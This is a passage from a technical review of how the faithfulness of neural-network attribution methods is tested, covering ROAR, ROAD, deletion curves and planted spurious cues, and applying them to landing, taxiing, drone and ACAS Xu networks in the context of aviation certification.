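Passing is necessary for using the method on that architecture and output. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass both the weight and label tests and still be uninformative for the purpose at hand. In an extreme case, a procedure could use the weights to seed a random number generator and overlay the resulting noise on the image. Its maps would change completely with every new set of weights but would explain nothing about the network.

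Passing the test is also not evidence that the network is safe, because the test compares a network only with randomised versions of itself. A landing network that depends entirely on approach lights can pass as easily as one that uses the runway, since randomising the weights removes either dependence. The result also does not carry over to a successor with different activation functions or a different architecture, as guided backpropagation's scores on the three detectors show, so a company that replaces its convolutional network with a transformer has to repeat the test.

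## Experiments on removed pixels, planted faults and repeatability

A map that responds to the network's weights can still highlight the wrong part of the frame. Randomisation tests cannot detect this, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Researchers instead check indirectly, by removing the highlighted pixels and measuring how the output changes, or by training a network to make a mistake whose cause they know. They also check whether a method gives the same result twice.

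### Deletion and insertion curves

If a map correctly identifies what a network uses, hiding the brightest areas first should ruin the output quickly. A deletion curve plots the output as pixels disappear in order of attribution, highest first. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The usual score is the area under the curve. For insertion, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, define it as

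AUC = (1/d) Σ c(i), summed over i from 1 to d

where d is the number of pixels and c(i) measures how closely the output with the i top-ranked pixels visible matches the output for the whole image. A good map has a large insertion area and a small deletion area. Sarpong and Commey count it as a virtue that such tests need no human labelling. The tests also bear directly on the input-output link, EASA's first goal, because they change the input and record the output.

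The deletion and insertion curves can favour different rankings even on a detector with a known formula. In the earlier example with the score 0.5R + 0.3RL + 0.1T, most methods ranked the runway surface first, the approach lights second and the terrain third. Deleting the regions in that order lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.07. Deleting the terrain before the lights gives 0.1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.03. A lower average is better for deletion, so the second order does better, because the lights add nothing to the score once the runway is hidden. For insertion, a higher average is better, and restoring the lights second gives 0.73, compared with 0.67 for restoring the terrain second.

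Møller and colleagues state that for one ranking to be best at every stage of an insertion curve, the best set of n features must always be part of the best set of n + 1. Suppose a network can estimate a runway's position roughly from the lights alone, but can locate it precisely only when both edge lines are present. The lights are then the best single feature and the two lines are the best pair, so no ranking can be best at both sizes.

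A full curve for an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 50,176 runs of the network. Møller and colleagues show that the area can be estimated from a random sample of points. If c(i) stays between 0 and 1, their bound implies that about 740 points are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

### Images unlike any in the training data

Replacing pixels in an image produces one unlike any the network saw in training. If the output then drops sharply, the cause may be the missing evidence or the image's strange appearance. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the appearance matters. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on equally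 damaged photographs reached 63.53 per cent, which shows that most of the information had survived but the first network could not use it.

The choice of fill also affects which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with fills such as noise, a single colour and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed so much between fills that a company could pick one that favours its preferred method. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution.

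Picard and colleagues prove that, even for a linear model, the best attribution method depends on how the pixels are altered. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, while adding noise changes it by the weight times the noise. For example, a dark patch of asphalt might have value 0.2 and weight 2, and a white marking value 0.9 and weight 1. Blacking them out changes the output by 0.4 and 0.9 respectively, so the marking should rank first. Adding 0.5 to each changes it by 1.0 and 0.5, so the asphalt should rank first. Gradient × input and integrated gradients are optimal when pixels are set to zero, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when noise is added.

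Picard and colleagues examined existing fills for removed pixels and found none that both removed information and kept the images familiar to the network. The classifier even assigned classes with high confidence to images made up entirely of fill. They propose using the network itself to generate a fill, by searching for an image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer at zero. An applicant who used such a fill would have to generate a new one after every retraining.

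More recently, *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reported that SHAP had a worse average insertion score than a random ranking. However, the test filled in missing values with random numbers, so it is open to the same objection about unfamiliar inputs.

### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate the two causes. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method and replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the mean colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Since the new network has learned from images with the same gaps, a fall in accuracy should mean the removed pixels carried information. They trained five networks for each setting and compared 18 attribution variants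 with a random ranking and an edge detector.

The first check of the design used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. A ranking that put those four last should fail the test. When the model was not retrained after features were removed, accuracy fell early, which made this ranking look quite good. Retraining kept accuracy level until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

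The table gives the accuracy in per cent after removing the 90 per cent of pixels ranked highest. Lower accuracy means a better ranking.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap (bird species) | Food 101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
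| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The three basic methods did worse than chance, and worse than an edge detector that does not use the network. Hooker and colleagues report this for every level of removal, although in their figures guided backpropagation is slightly ahead of random at 10 per cent. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help either. When it was used to select 90 per cent of the pixels for removal from the bird photographs, the new network still reached 65.02 per cent accuracy, almost as high as with intact images. Only two variants clearly beat chance: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

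These figures do not show which pixels the original network used. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, ROAR evaluates a retrained network rather than the one that produced the maps. If the runway surface and the approach lights both reveal a runway's position, a network retrained without the surface can use the lights instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR would then give a poor score to a map that faithfully highlighted the surface. An authority approves one particular network, so testing a retrained version provides only weak evidence about the approved network's input-output link.

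### What the shape of the gap gives away

The retrained network can also learn the answer from the position or shape of the removed area, which would be a severe weakness for runway detection. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR greys it out, but the retrained network can still tell the side from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, so the good map fails the test. A landing network's task is also to locate something. If a faithful map led ROAR to cover every runway in grey, the retrained network could find the four corners from the outline of the grey area.

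This happens with ordinary classifiers too. Using the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the shapes of the gaps left by removed pixels. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills in the removed pixels so that a network can hardly detect where they were. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct ones and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones, plus a little noise. Where missing pixels touch, ROAD solves their equations simultaneously.

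The change made the tests much more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first should rank the methods similarly to removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new fill. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary, since rankings with and without it now had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds, and it also allows ROAD to test the very network an applicant wants to certify.

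*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies ROAD to three ImageNet classifiers because standard insertion and deletion can leak information through the shape of the gaps left by missing pixels. The ROAD scores varied little between random seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.003.

A stable score can still reward the wrong property. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps after computing them. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about what the network does. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

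Compact gaps destroy more of an object than scattered ones. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image without using any attribution map. The retrained network reached 71 per cent accuracy when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28 per cent when they removed one random rectangle. An earlier experiment with ROAR, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), gave results consistent with this. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, and another method matched it once the researchers smoothed that method's maps.

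The runway is near the middle of most approach frames, so a fixed round blob in the centre of every frame would cover it. The blob would probably do well in a removal test, and it would be the same for every network.

Møller and colleagues optimise the insertion area directly. They leave the network under study unchanged and train a second network to rank the pixels of each image, rewarding it when the top-ranked pixels reproduce the original output. The resulting maps score better than those of other methods on insertion and deletion, and they also pass the randomisation test. An applicant who used this technique could not cite a good insertion score as independent evidence, because the technique maximises that score.

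### Faults planted in the training data

A developer who uses attribution maps to search for residual bias, EASA's second goal, needs to know whether a map would reveal a spurious cue that the network relied on. The most direct test is to train a network to rely on a known cue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to distinguish birds from dogs, after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network assigned 97 per cent of them to the animal they had been paired with, which showed that it had learned the cue.

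The attribution maps highlighted the backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity to compare them with two versions of the correct map. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a map of the background's own attribution with the animal left out. Most scored between 0.5 and 0.7 against a stricter ideal map, with the whole background bright and the animal dark, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which clearly performed best under ROAR, scored only 0.06 and 0.08. Their maps may differ from an evenly bright background because they concentrate on a few spots, but an applicant who chose a method by its ROAR score would have chosen one of the two that did worst on this measure.

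Wrong labels were harder to detect. The researchers flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images and compared the maps for those images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps showed almost no sign of the wrong labels. An engineer therefore could not rely on the maps to reveal that some runways had been labelled with the wrong corner coordinates.

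The maps also did not show when an image came from outside the network's intended domain. For pictures of clothing, a network trained on clothing and one trained on ImageNet photographs produced gradient maps with a similarity of 0.57. A reviewer would see the outline of a shirt in both maps, although the two networks ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. With gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant network did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended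 it. They firmly rejected networks with other faults, but mainly because they saw that the predicted breeds were wrong. A landing network that relies on approach lights gives correct answers wherever there are lights, so testers would not be able to detect the fault from its predictions there.

### Cues the examiner does not know about

In 2020 the researchers knew where to look, but an engineer searching for residual bias usually does not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore examined what a person without that knowledge would see. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, pairing each cue with a single class.

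The researchers confirmed each fault without using attribution, by adding the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes and counting how often it switched to the class associated with the cue. They counted networks that switched in more than 85 per cent of cases as faulty, and those that switched in fewer than 10 per cent as sound. The table gives the structural similarity of the maps for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate a child's age group. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high.

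| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network with tag in view, and ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network with tag in view, and ideal map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound network, no tag in view | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Every method highlighted the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but the methods also highlighted it when the network hardly used it (second row). The gradient's scores in these two cases differ by only 0.09. On the dog photographs, the sound network's gradient maps resembled the ideal map of the tag more closely (0.76) than the faulty network's did (0.71). A map that highlights the approach lights is therefore a reason to test the network on images without them, but it does not establish that the network depends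 on them.

The third row describes an examiner who has only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of these images do not reveal the fault. Except with guided backpropagation, the faulty network's maps were only weakly similar to the sound network's. But an examiner could hardly use this difference, because an applicant submits one network, without a sound version for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses the same situation but argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues.

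All four methods failed on the blurred background. On the hand X-rays, similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.21, even when the cue was present. Blur has no outline for a heat map to highlight. Haze, lens tint or video compression could be the same kind of cue for a landing network if they were correlated with certain airfields in the training data.

The study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were warned about possible spurious cues. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a faulty network a median rating of 3 out of 5, whether or not they had been warned, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the network. Only TCAV led to rejection, with a median of 2, and only among people who had been warned. TCAV measures how strongly a class responds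 to a concept that the user defines with example images, so someone must already have thought of the hospital tag to test for it.

### The husky and the watermark

Attribution has nevertheless exposed cues that classifiers actually used. In the best-known case, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's 2016 paper on LIME, a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow behind it. Wang and colleagues, among others, cite this case as a reason to explain networks. The researchers had planted the fault by choosing training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing the LIME explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

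The students did much better than the participants in 2022, but their task was easier. Snow filled the background of the photographs, and the ten predictions included a husky in snow that the classifier called a wolf. Nearly half of the students suspected the snow before they saw any explanation.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues found a cue that nobody had planted by applying layer-wise relevance propagation to an older type of image classifier. The maps for horses highlighted a photographer's source tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the dataset's horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier reported a horse. They also developed a procedure that sorts the maps for a whole dataset into groups, so that a person can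 look at a few typical patterns instead of thousands of images.

This case shows that an examiner can sometimes find a cue without suspecting it beforehand. According to Adebayo and colleagues, however, the examiner must look at images that contain the cue and explain the output that it affects. Both conditions held for the horses. If a fifth of the images contain the cue, ten randomly chosen maps have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one example. If only one image in a hundred contains it, the chance is about 10 per cent. An engineer who already suspects the cue can select images that contain it instead of sampling at random.

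The examiner must also recognise that the cue is illegitimate. A source tag clearly has nothing to do with horses, but approach lights are harder to judge because pilots use them to find the runway. An examiner may take a map that highlights them as a sign that the network is using an appropriate cue. The map becomes evidence of residual bias only once someone asks how the network performs at an airfield without approach lights.

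Other benchmarks with a known correct answer gave similar results. Adebayo and colleagues cite two such studies from 2021. In one, Zhou and colleagues controlled which features a network depended on and found attribution ineffective for cues that are not visible. In the other, Kim and colleagues found that methods often highlighted irrelevant features even in simple artificial tasks. Many newer evaluations use a different kind of reference answer. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares its maps with the outlines of the objects in the photographs. A high score on that comparison, like Grad-CAM's good overlap with labelled objects, is not evidence that a map is faithful.

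### Different methods on the same frame

When engineers have no known correct explanation to check a map against, they often compute several and hope that the maps agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about the same prediction. Data scientists who faced such conflicts tended to resolve them with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

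One of their measures is the share of features that two methods both place among the top k:

agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

A stricter measure also requires a feature to have the same rank in both lists. In the three-region example, the top two regions are the runway surface and the lights under Shapley values, and the lights and the terrain under integrated gradients with an unlit runway as the baseline. The agreement is 1/2 on the first measure and 0 on the stricter one, because no region has the same rank in both lists. Both attributions are correct for the comparison they make.

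Two methods can therefore disagree without either being faulty. They can also agree when their maps are wrong, since two methods that both respond to edges will agree on a runway's edge lines whatever the network does. An applicant that submits only one map should still explain why it chose that method, because another might have led the authority to a different conclusion.

### Repeated runs and neighbouring frames

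Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients involve no chance, so a second calculation with the same settings gives the same map, apart from rounding. LIME, SmoothGrad and sampled SHAP draw random numbers. In the three-region example, the lights add 0 or 0.3 to the score, depending on the order. With n random orders, the estimated Shapley value has a standard error of

0.15 / √n

LIME has the same standard error for n random masks if it weights them all equally and n is large. With n = 25 the error is 0.03, a fifth of the true value of 0.15, so one run might easily give 0.12 and the next 0.18. With n = 400 it is 0.0075. In a real frame with 50 superpixels, many shares are small, as a faint spurious cue's would be, and their order can still change from run to run with many more masks than the largest shares need to settle.

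Engineers often fix the random seed, which lets an authority reproduce the attribution map exactly. The sampling error remains, because the seed only selects the same sample every time. An applicant can measure this error by computing the map with several seeds and reporting the spread. Collision avoidance networks have so few inputs that engineers can compute exact Shapley values, which have no sampling error.

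An attribution map can also change when the image does, even if the output stays the same. Suppose x in the earlier ripple of 0.01 sin(100x) in a runway coordinate is the brightness of one pixel. If x rises from 0 to π/100, or about 0.03, the ripple is zero before and after, but its contribution to the gradient changes from +1 to −1. If the rest of the gradient is smaller than 1 in magnitude, the pixel's attribution changes sign between two frames that look identical. According to several studies that Adebayo and colleagues cite, people can also deliberately alter explanations without visibly changing the network's outputs.

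This instability matters most for EASA's third goal, the absence of unintended behaviours. If the map changes completely when a cloud slightly dims the scene, a finite set of maps cannot represent the frames in between, even if each map looks sensible by itself.

Researchers measure a map's stability by slightly disturbing the image many times and averaging the change in the map. Møller and colleagues report that their trained ranking network does well on such a measure. A good score doesn't show that a map is faithful, because a method that returned the same central blob for every frame would be perfectly stable. Also, if the network responds erratically to small changes in brightness, a faithful map has to be erratic too. An engineer who sees a map jump between neighbouring frames should therefore check how the network's reported corners respond to similarly small changes in the image before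 smoothing the map.

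## Attribution studies on landing, taxiing and collision-avoidance networks

Researchers ran almost all of these experiments on networks that classify photographs, digits or X-rays. Only a few published studies apply attribution methods to networks that help fly an aircraft, and some of those present attribution maps without testing whether the maps are faithful.

Attribution is more common in ground-based aviation software. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) reviews studies that used SHAP to identify the variables driving predictions of runway conditions, to interpret a model that helps choose an airport's runway configuration, and to analyse hard landings. Another study used Grad-CAM to interpret assessments of pilots' performance. None of these models locates a runway or chooses a manoeuvre in flight, and an analyst who doubts an explanation can set it aside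 and check the flight records.

### Landing networks

Public research on runway detection is recent. According to *LARD* (2023), which introduced a public dataset of approach images, only private companies were then using deep learning to find runways with a forward-looking camera. It names projects by Airbus and Daedalean, whose networks and training data were not public. Later work on the dataset has concentrated on accuracy. *YOLO-RWY* (2024), for example, illustrates its runway detector with boxes drawn over frames taken in rain, snow and fog. The boxes show where the network detected a runway, but not which parts of the frame it relied on.

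Published attribution studies of landing networks are hard to find. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes the successor to the LARD dataset, reviews work on detection pipelines, calibrated uncertainty estimates, runtime monitoring and formal verification. In *Alexa, land the plane!*, the German aviation research centre ZAL describes a project that began in June 2021 with certification as its goal. The team planned to use heat maps to find out why a network judges a place suitable for a drone to land, but the article gives no results.

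Some engineers look for explainability without using attribution methods. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, design a "Smart Eye" that detects lights, surfaces and markers to help pilots land in poor visibility. They argue that validation data and statistics on all output classes can make such a system explainable. These statistics would show how often the detector is right, but they would not reveal that it depended on approach lights if nearly every runway in the validation data had them. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, study a runway network's internal representation instead.

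Such studies can still be done before the first large projects reach a certification authority. Airbus demonstrated its Vision Landing Application in June 2026, but SAE's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) describes it as a research project far from certification. The outputs that need explaining are also still changing. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026), which Airbus supported, presents a method for detecting a runway's key lines, and its developers would have to decide again which number an attribution should explain.

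### Taxiing networks

There appears to be no published saliency, LIME or SHAP study of TaxiNet, the network Boeing used for its taxiing research. *VeriX* (2022) explains a version of the network with formal methods instead.

Networks that are called TaxiNet or perform the same task vary widely in size, which limits how far an attribution result for one would apply to the others. The network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The version in *VeriX* takes greyscale images of 27 by 54 pixels. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) uses a network with only 32 ReLUs, trained on images of 8 by 16 pixels, partly because a small network is quicker to verify. With 128 pixels for the whole scene, one pixel may cover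 both the centreline and the pavement next to it, and no attribution method can separate the two.

A faithfulness test from research on cars would suit this function. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) examines PilotNet, which steers a car from camera images. The researchers took all the regions that their saliency method marked as important, widened them by 30 pixels, and shifted only those regions sideways. If the saliency map was right, the steering angle should change significantly.

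A taxiing network would allow a stricter version of this test, because its output has a physical unit. In a simulator, an engineer could repaint the centreline half a metre to the left and leave the grass, edge lines and horizon unchanged. If the network uses the centreline, as its attribution map suggests, the estimated sideways distance should change by half a metre. If it changes by only 0.2 metres, the estimate also depends on other parts of the scene. The test could not reuse the 30-pixel margin, which would cover the full height of a 27-pixel-high image.

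### Traffic detection and objects seen from drones

Attribution for camera-based traffic detection seems to be limited to a few worked examples by EASA and Daedalean. Researchers could do more with *AVOIDDS* (2023), which provides a large set of labelled images of other aircraft, baseline detectors and a simulator that measures how detection errors affect collision avoidance. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) trained a detector on 10,000 simulated images in which the other aircraft was equally likely to appear anywhere in the field of view. This removed one possible spurious cue before training, since the detector could not learn that traffic usually appears near the centre.

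The most thorough tests come from a related task, detecting vehicles and people in drone images. The review *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023) mentions early studies that applied Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP to YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on the VisDrone image collection. Hogan's doctoral thesis, *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), combines several checks that other researchers developed for classifiers.

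Hogan adapted Grad-CAM to produce a separate map for each detected object, and randomised the detector's weights in a cascade to see whether the maps changed. He then obscured the regions the maps marked as important, and measured how many boxes the detector still found in each class and how its confidence changed. This second test has the usual weakness that partly obscured images are unlike the training data.

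To test KernelSHAP, Hogan deliberately created a faulty detector by training it on images in which cars carried an artificial marker, and trained a control detector on images without the marker. He compared the two detectors' attribution maps for a car with the marker, and examined the faulty detector's maps for cars without it. The control matters because Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of a sound network can highlight a planted cue almost as strongly as maps of a faulty one. A study without a control could therefore count a highlighted marker as a success even if the method highlights every conspicuous object.

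Hogan also measured how accurately the maps identified the marker for boxes of three sizes. This breakdown by size would be useful for landing, because a cue that stands out on a large object may disappear when the object covers only a few pixels.

The planted marker was easier to find than many real cues would be, because it was compact and visible and the examiner knew what to look for. KernelSHAP also took its superpixels only from an area around the box under study, so nothing outside that area could receive any attribution. A runway box may exclude most of the approach lights, which stand in front of the threshold. An applicant who copied this set-up would have to extend the area well beyond the runway, or the search for residual bias could miss these lights, the cue that engineers worry about most.

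The thesis leaves the step from local to global explanations to future work, so it does not offer a way to show that unintended behaviours are absent. It also uses a third method, which Hogan and Aouf (2025) published separately in *DetDSHAP*, to prune networks by removing parts that contribute little. Attribution used this way is a design tool, and the developer has to verify the pruned network again.

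### Drone obstacle avoidance

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Aouf and Song, 2020) explains a network that steers a small quadrotor around obstacles. The network takes a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance, and six measurements such as the distance to the goal and the angle towards it. It outputs a forward speed, a climb speed and a turning rate every tenth of a second. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated field of stones, and the quadrotor reached its goal in about 75 per cent of flights.

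SHAP-CAM, the method developed by He and colleagues, resembles Grad-CAM but weights each channel by its SHAP value instead of its average gradient. They prefer SHAP values because these add up to the change in output, but the map does not preserve this property. Suppose two channels each have a SHAP value of 0.5, and their average activations are 1 and 4. They contributed equally to the output, but SHAP-CAM multiplies each channel's activations by its SHAP value, so the second channel adds four times as much brightness to the map.

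He and colleagues describe their baseline precisely, which few studies do. It combines a depth image without obstacles with measurements for a drone that has just taken off, is not moving and has its goal 70 metres straight ahead. For this input, the network commands a forward speed of 3.71 metres per second and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second, although the drone does not need to turn. This tendency to turn right may be what EASA calls residual bias, but the SHAP values cannot show or explain it because each one describes a difference from the baseline output.

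The baseline also distorts the text that accompanies the maps, because the software labels each command by comparing it with the baseline output. In one flight it reported "slow down" when the drone had only just taken off, because the commanded speed was below the baseline speed of 3.71 metres per second. The software could also label a command to fly straight as a left turn.

The researchers discuss three moments of that flight. The explanation attributes the right turn at the first moment to the angle between the drone's heading and the goal. It attributes the manoeuvres at the other two to the image, and the heat map for one of them highlights the edge of a stone. He and colleagues also averaged SHAP values over 20 flights with 2,858 steps and found that the angle to the goal mattered most for turning, as it should for a sensible controller. They conclude that the explanations are useful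 and reasonable, but admit that some make no sense, and plan to use the explanations to improve the network.

That plan assumes that a senseless explanation indicates a fault in the network, but the fault could equally lie in the explanation method. He and colleagues report no faithfulness test that could distinguish the two. For example, they could have erased the stone from the depth image and checked whether the drone still turned. They also chose to explain a successful flight, although a quarter of the flights failed and the failures would have been more informative.

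The explanations also do not apply to the network that flew outdoors. For the real flights, He and colleagues trained the network again in a different simulator, with trees as obstacles and only two outputs. It avoided a tree and reached the goal, but its commands oscillated in a way they had not in simulation. The researchers suspect that differences between simulated and real images or flight dynamics caused this, but they did not use attribution to find the cause.

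*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses DeepSHAP, the approximation that He and colleagues also used, to detect adversarial attacks on a drone guidance network. These attacks are inputs altered to mislead the network. Detection only requires the SHAP values to look different during an attack. They could do so without being faithful, so a high detection rate would not make them evidence for the input-output link.

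*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) provides the least evidence. It describes a simulated aircraft that learns to reach a target without entering a no-fly zone. The inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, its distance to the target and the coordinates of the zone's centre. The researchers plot the gradient for each input in a bar chart, using one sample flight as an example, and report that the zone's coordinates dominate when the aircraft is near the zone.

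The size of a gradient depends on the unit of the input. Suppose the turning command changes by 0.001 per metre of distance and by 2 per radian of heading. The second gradient is 2,000 times larger, yet moving 100 metres and turning 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) both change the command by 0.1. Scaling all the bars by a common factor would not remove this effect.

The finding is also odd because a network that avoids the zone should respond to the aircraft's position relative to it, which is the difference between the two sets of coordinates. Moving the zone 100 metres east should have the opposite effect to moving the aircraft 100 metres east, so the bars for the two should be equally long. If the zone's bars are much longer, either the inputs have different scales or the network has learned something other than relative position. An engineer could find out which by moving the aircraft and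 the zone together, with the other inputs fixed, and checking whether the command stays the same.

| Study | Network and data | Method | Cases | Faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogan | Object detector, drone images | Grad-CAM | Counts by object class | Randomised weights, obscured regions |
| Hogan | Detectors trained with and without a marker on cars | KernelSHAP | Accuracy for three sizes of object | Planted marker with control, deletion and insertion |
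| He and colleagues | Obstacle avoidance, depth images and six measurements, simulated | SHAP-CAM and SHAP | Three moments in detail, averages over 2,858 steps | None reported |
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* | Avoiding a no-fly zone, a few measurements, simulated | Gradient | One sample flight | None reported |

### Exact Shapley values for ACAS Xu

No attribution study of ACAS Xu seems to have been published, although its networks would be the easiest to explain. The original tables need more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics, while the 45 networks that replace them need about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports that each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

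*Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists the network's inputs as the distance to the other aircraft, the angle at which it appears, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, which *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) lists as clear of conflict, weak left and right turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns of 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

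With a single baseline, an engineer can compute exact Shapley values for these five inputs from 32 runs of the network, one for each way of taking some inputs from the encounter and the rest from the baseline. An input's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the score changes when that input is switched from its baseline value to its encounter value. Each change has a weight of 1/5 if none or all four of the other inputs come from the encounter, 1/20 if one or three do, and 1/30 if two do. The same 32 runs give the Shapley values for all five scores.

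The low score wins, so a positive share in the score for "clear of conflict" counts against that advice. It is less confusing to explain a margin, such as

m = score for clear of conflict − score for strong left turn

which is positive when the turn is preferred to no action. By linearity, each input's share of the margin is the difference between its shares of the two scores.

An exact calculation still depends on the baseline. To see how much, replace the network with a formula for two aircraft flying straight at each other:

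m = 30 − distance / (own speed + other speed)

The fraction is the time to collision in seconds. When the aircraft are 2,000 metres apart and each flies at 100 metres per second, it is 10 seconds, and the margin is 20 in favour of turning. The angles are the same in the encounter and the baselines, so their shares are zero.

| Baseline | Share of distance | Share of own speed | Share of other speed | Sum |
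|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 m apart, 100 m/s each | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 10,000 m apart, 50 m/s each | 57.8 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 90 |
| 0 m apart, 100 m/s each | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

If the baseline is a distance of zero, the share attributed to distance is negative, as though an aircraft only 2,000 metres away were a reason not to turn. This is correct relative to the baseline, because 2,000 metres is less urgent than a collision in progress. But no value can represent the absence of distance, since two aircraft are always some distance apart. Many developers rescale the inputs so that their averages become zero. A baseline of zero then stands for the average distance, which changes the meaning of the share.

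Averaging angles can also give misleading results. An aircraft at 170 degrees to the right and one at 170 degrees to the left are both almost directly behind, but the average of +170 and −170 is 0, which means straight ahead. A baseline that uses average inputs to represent the absence of traffic could therefore place an aircraft in the most threatening position.

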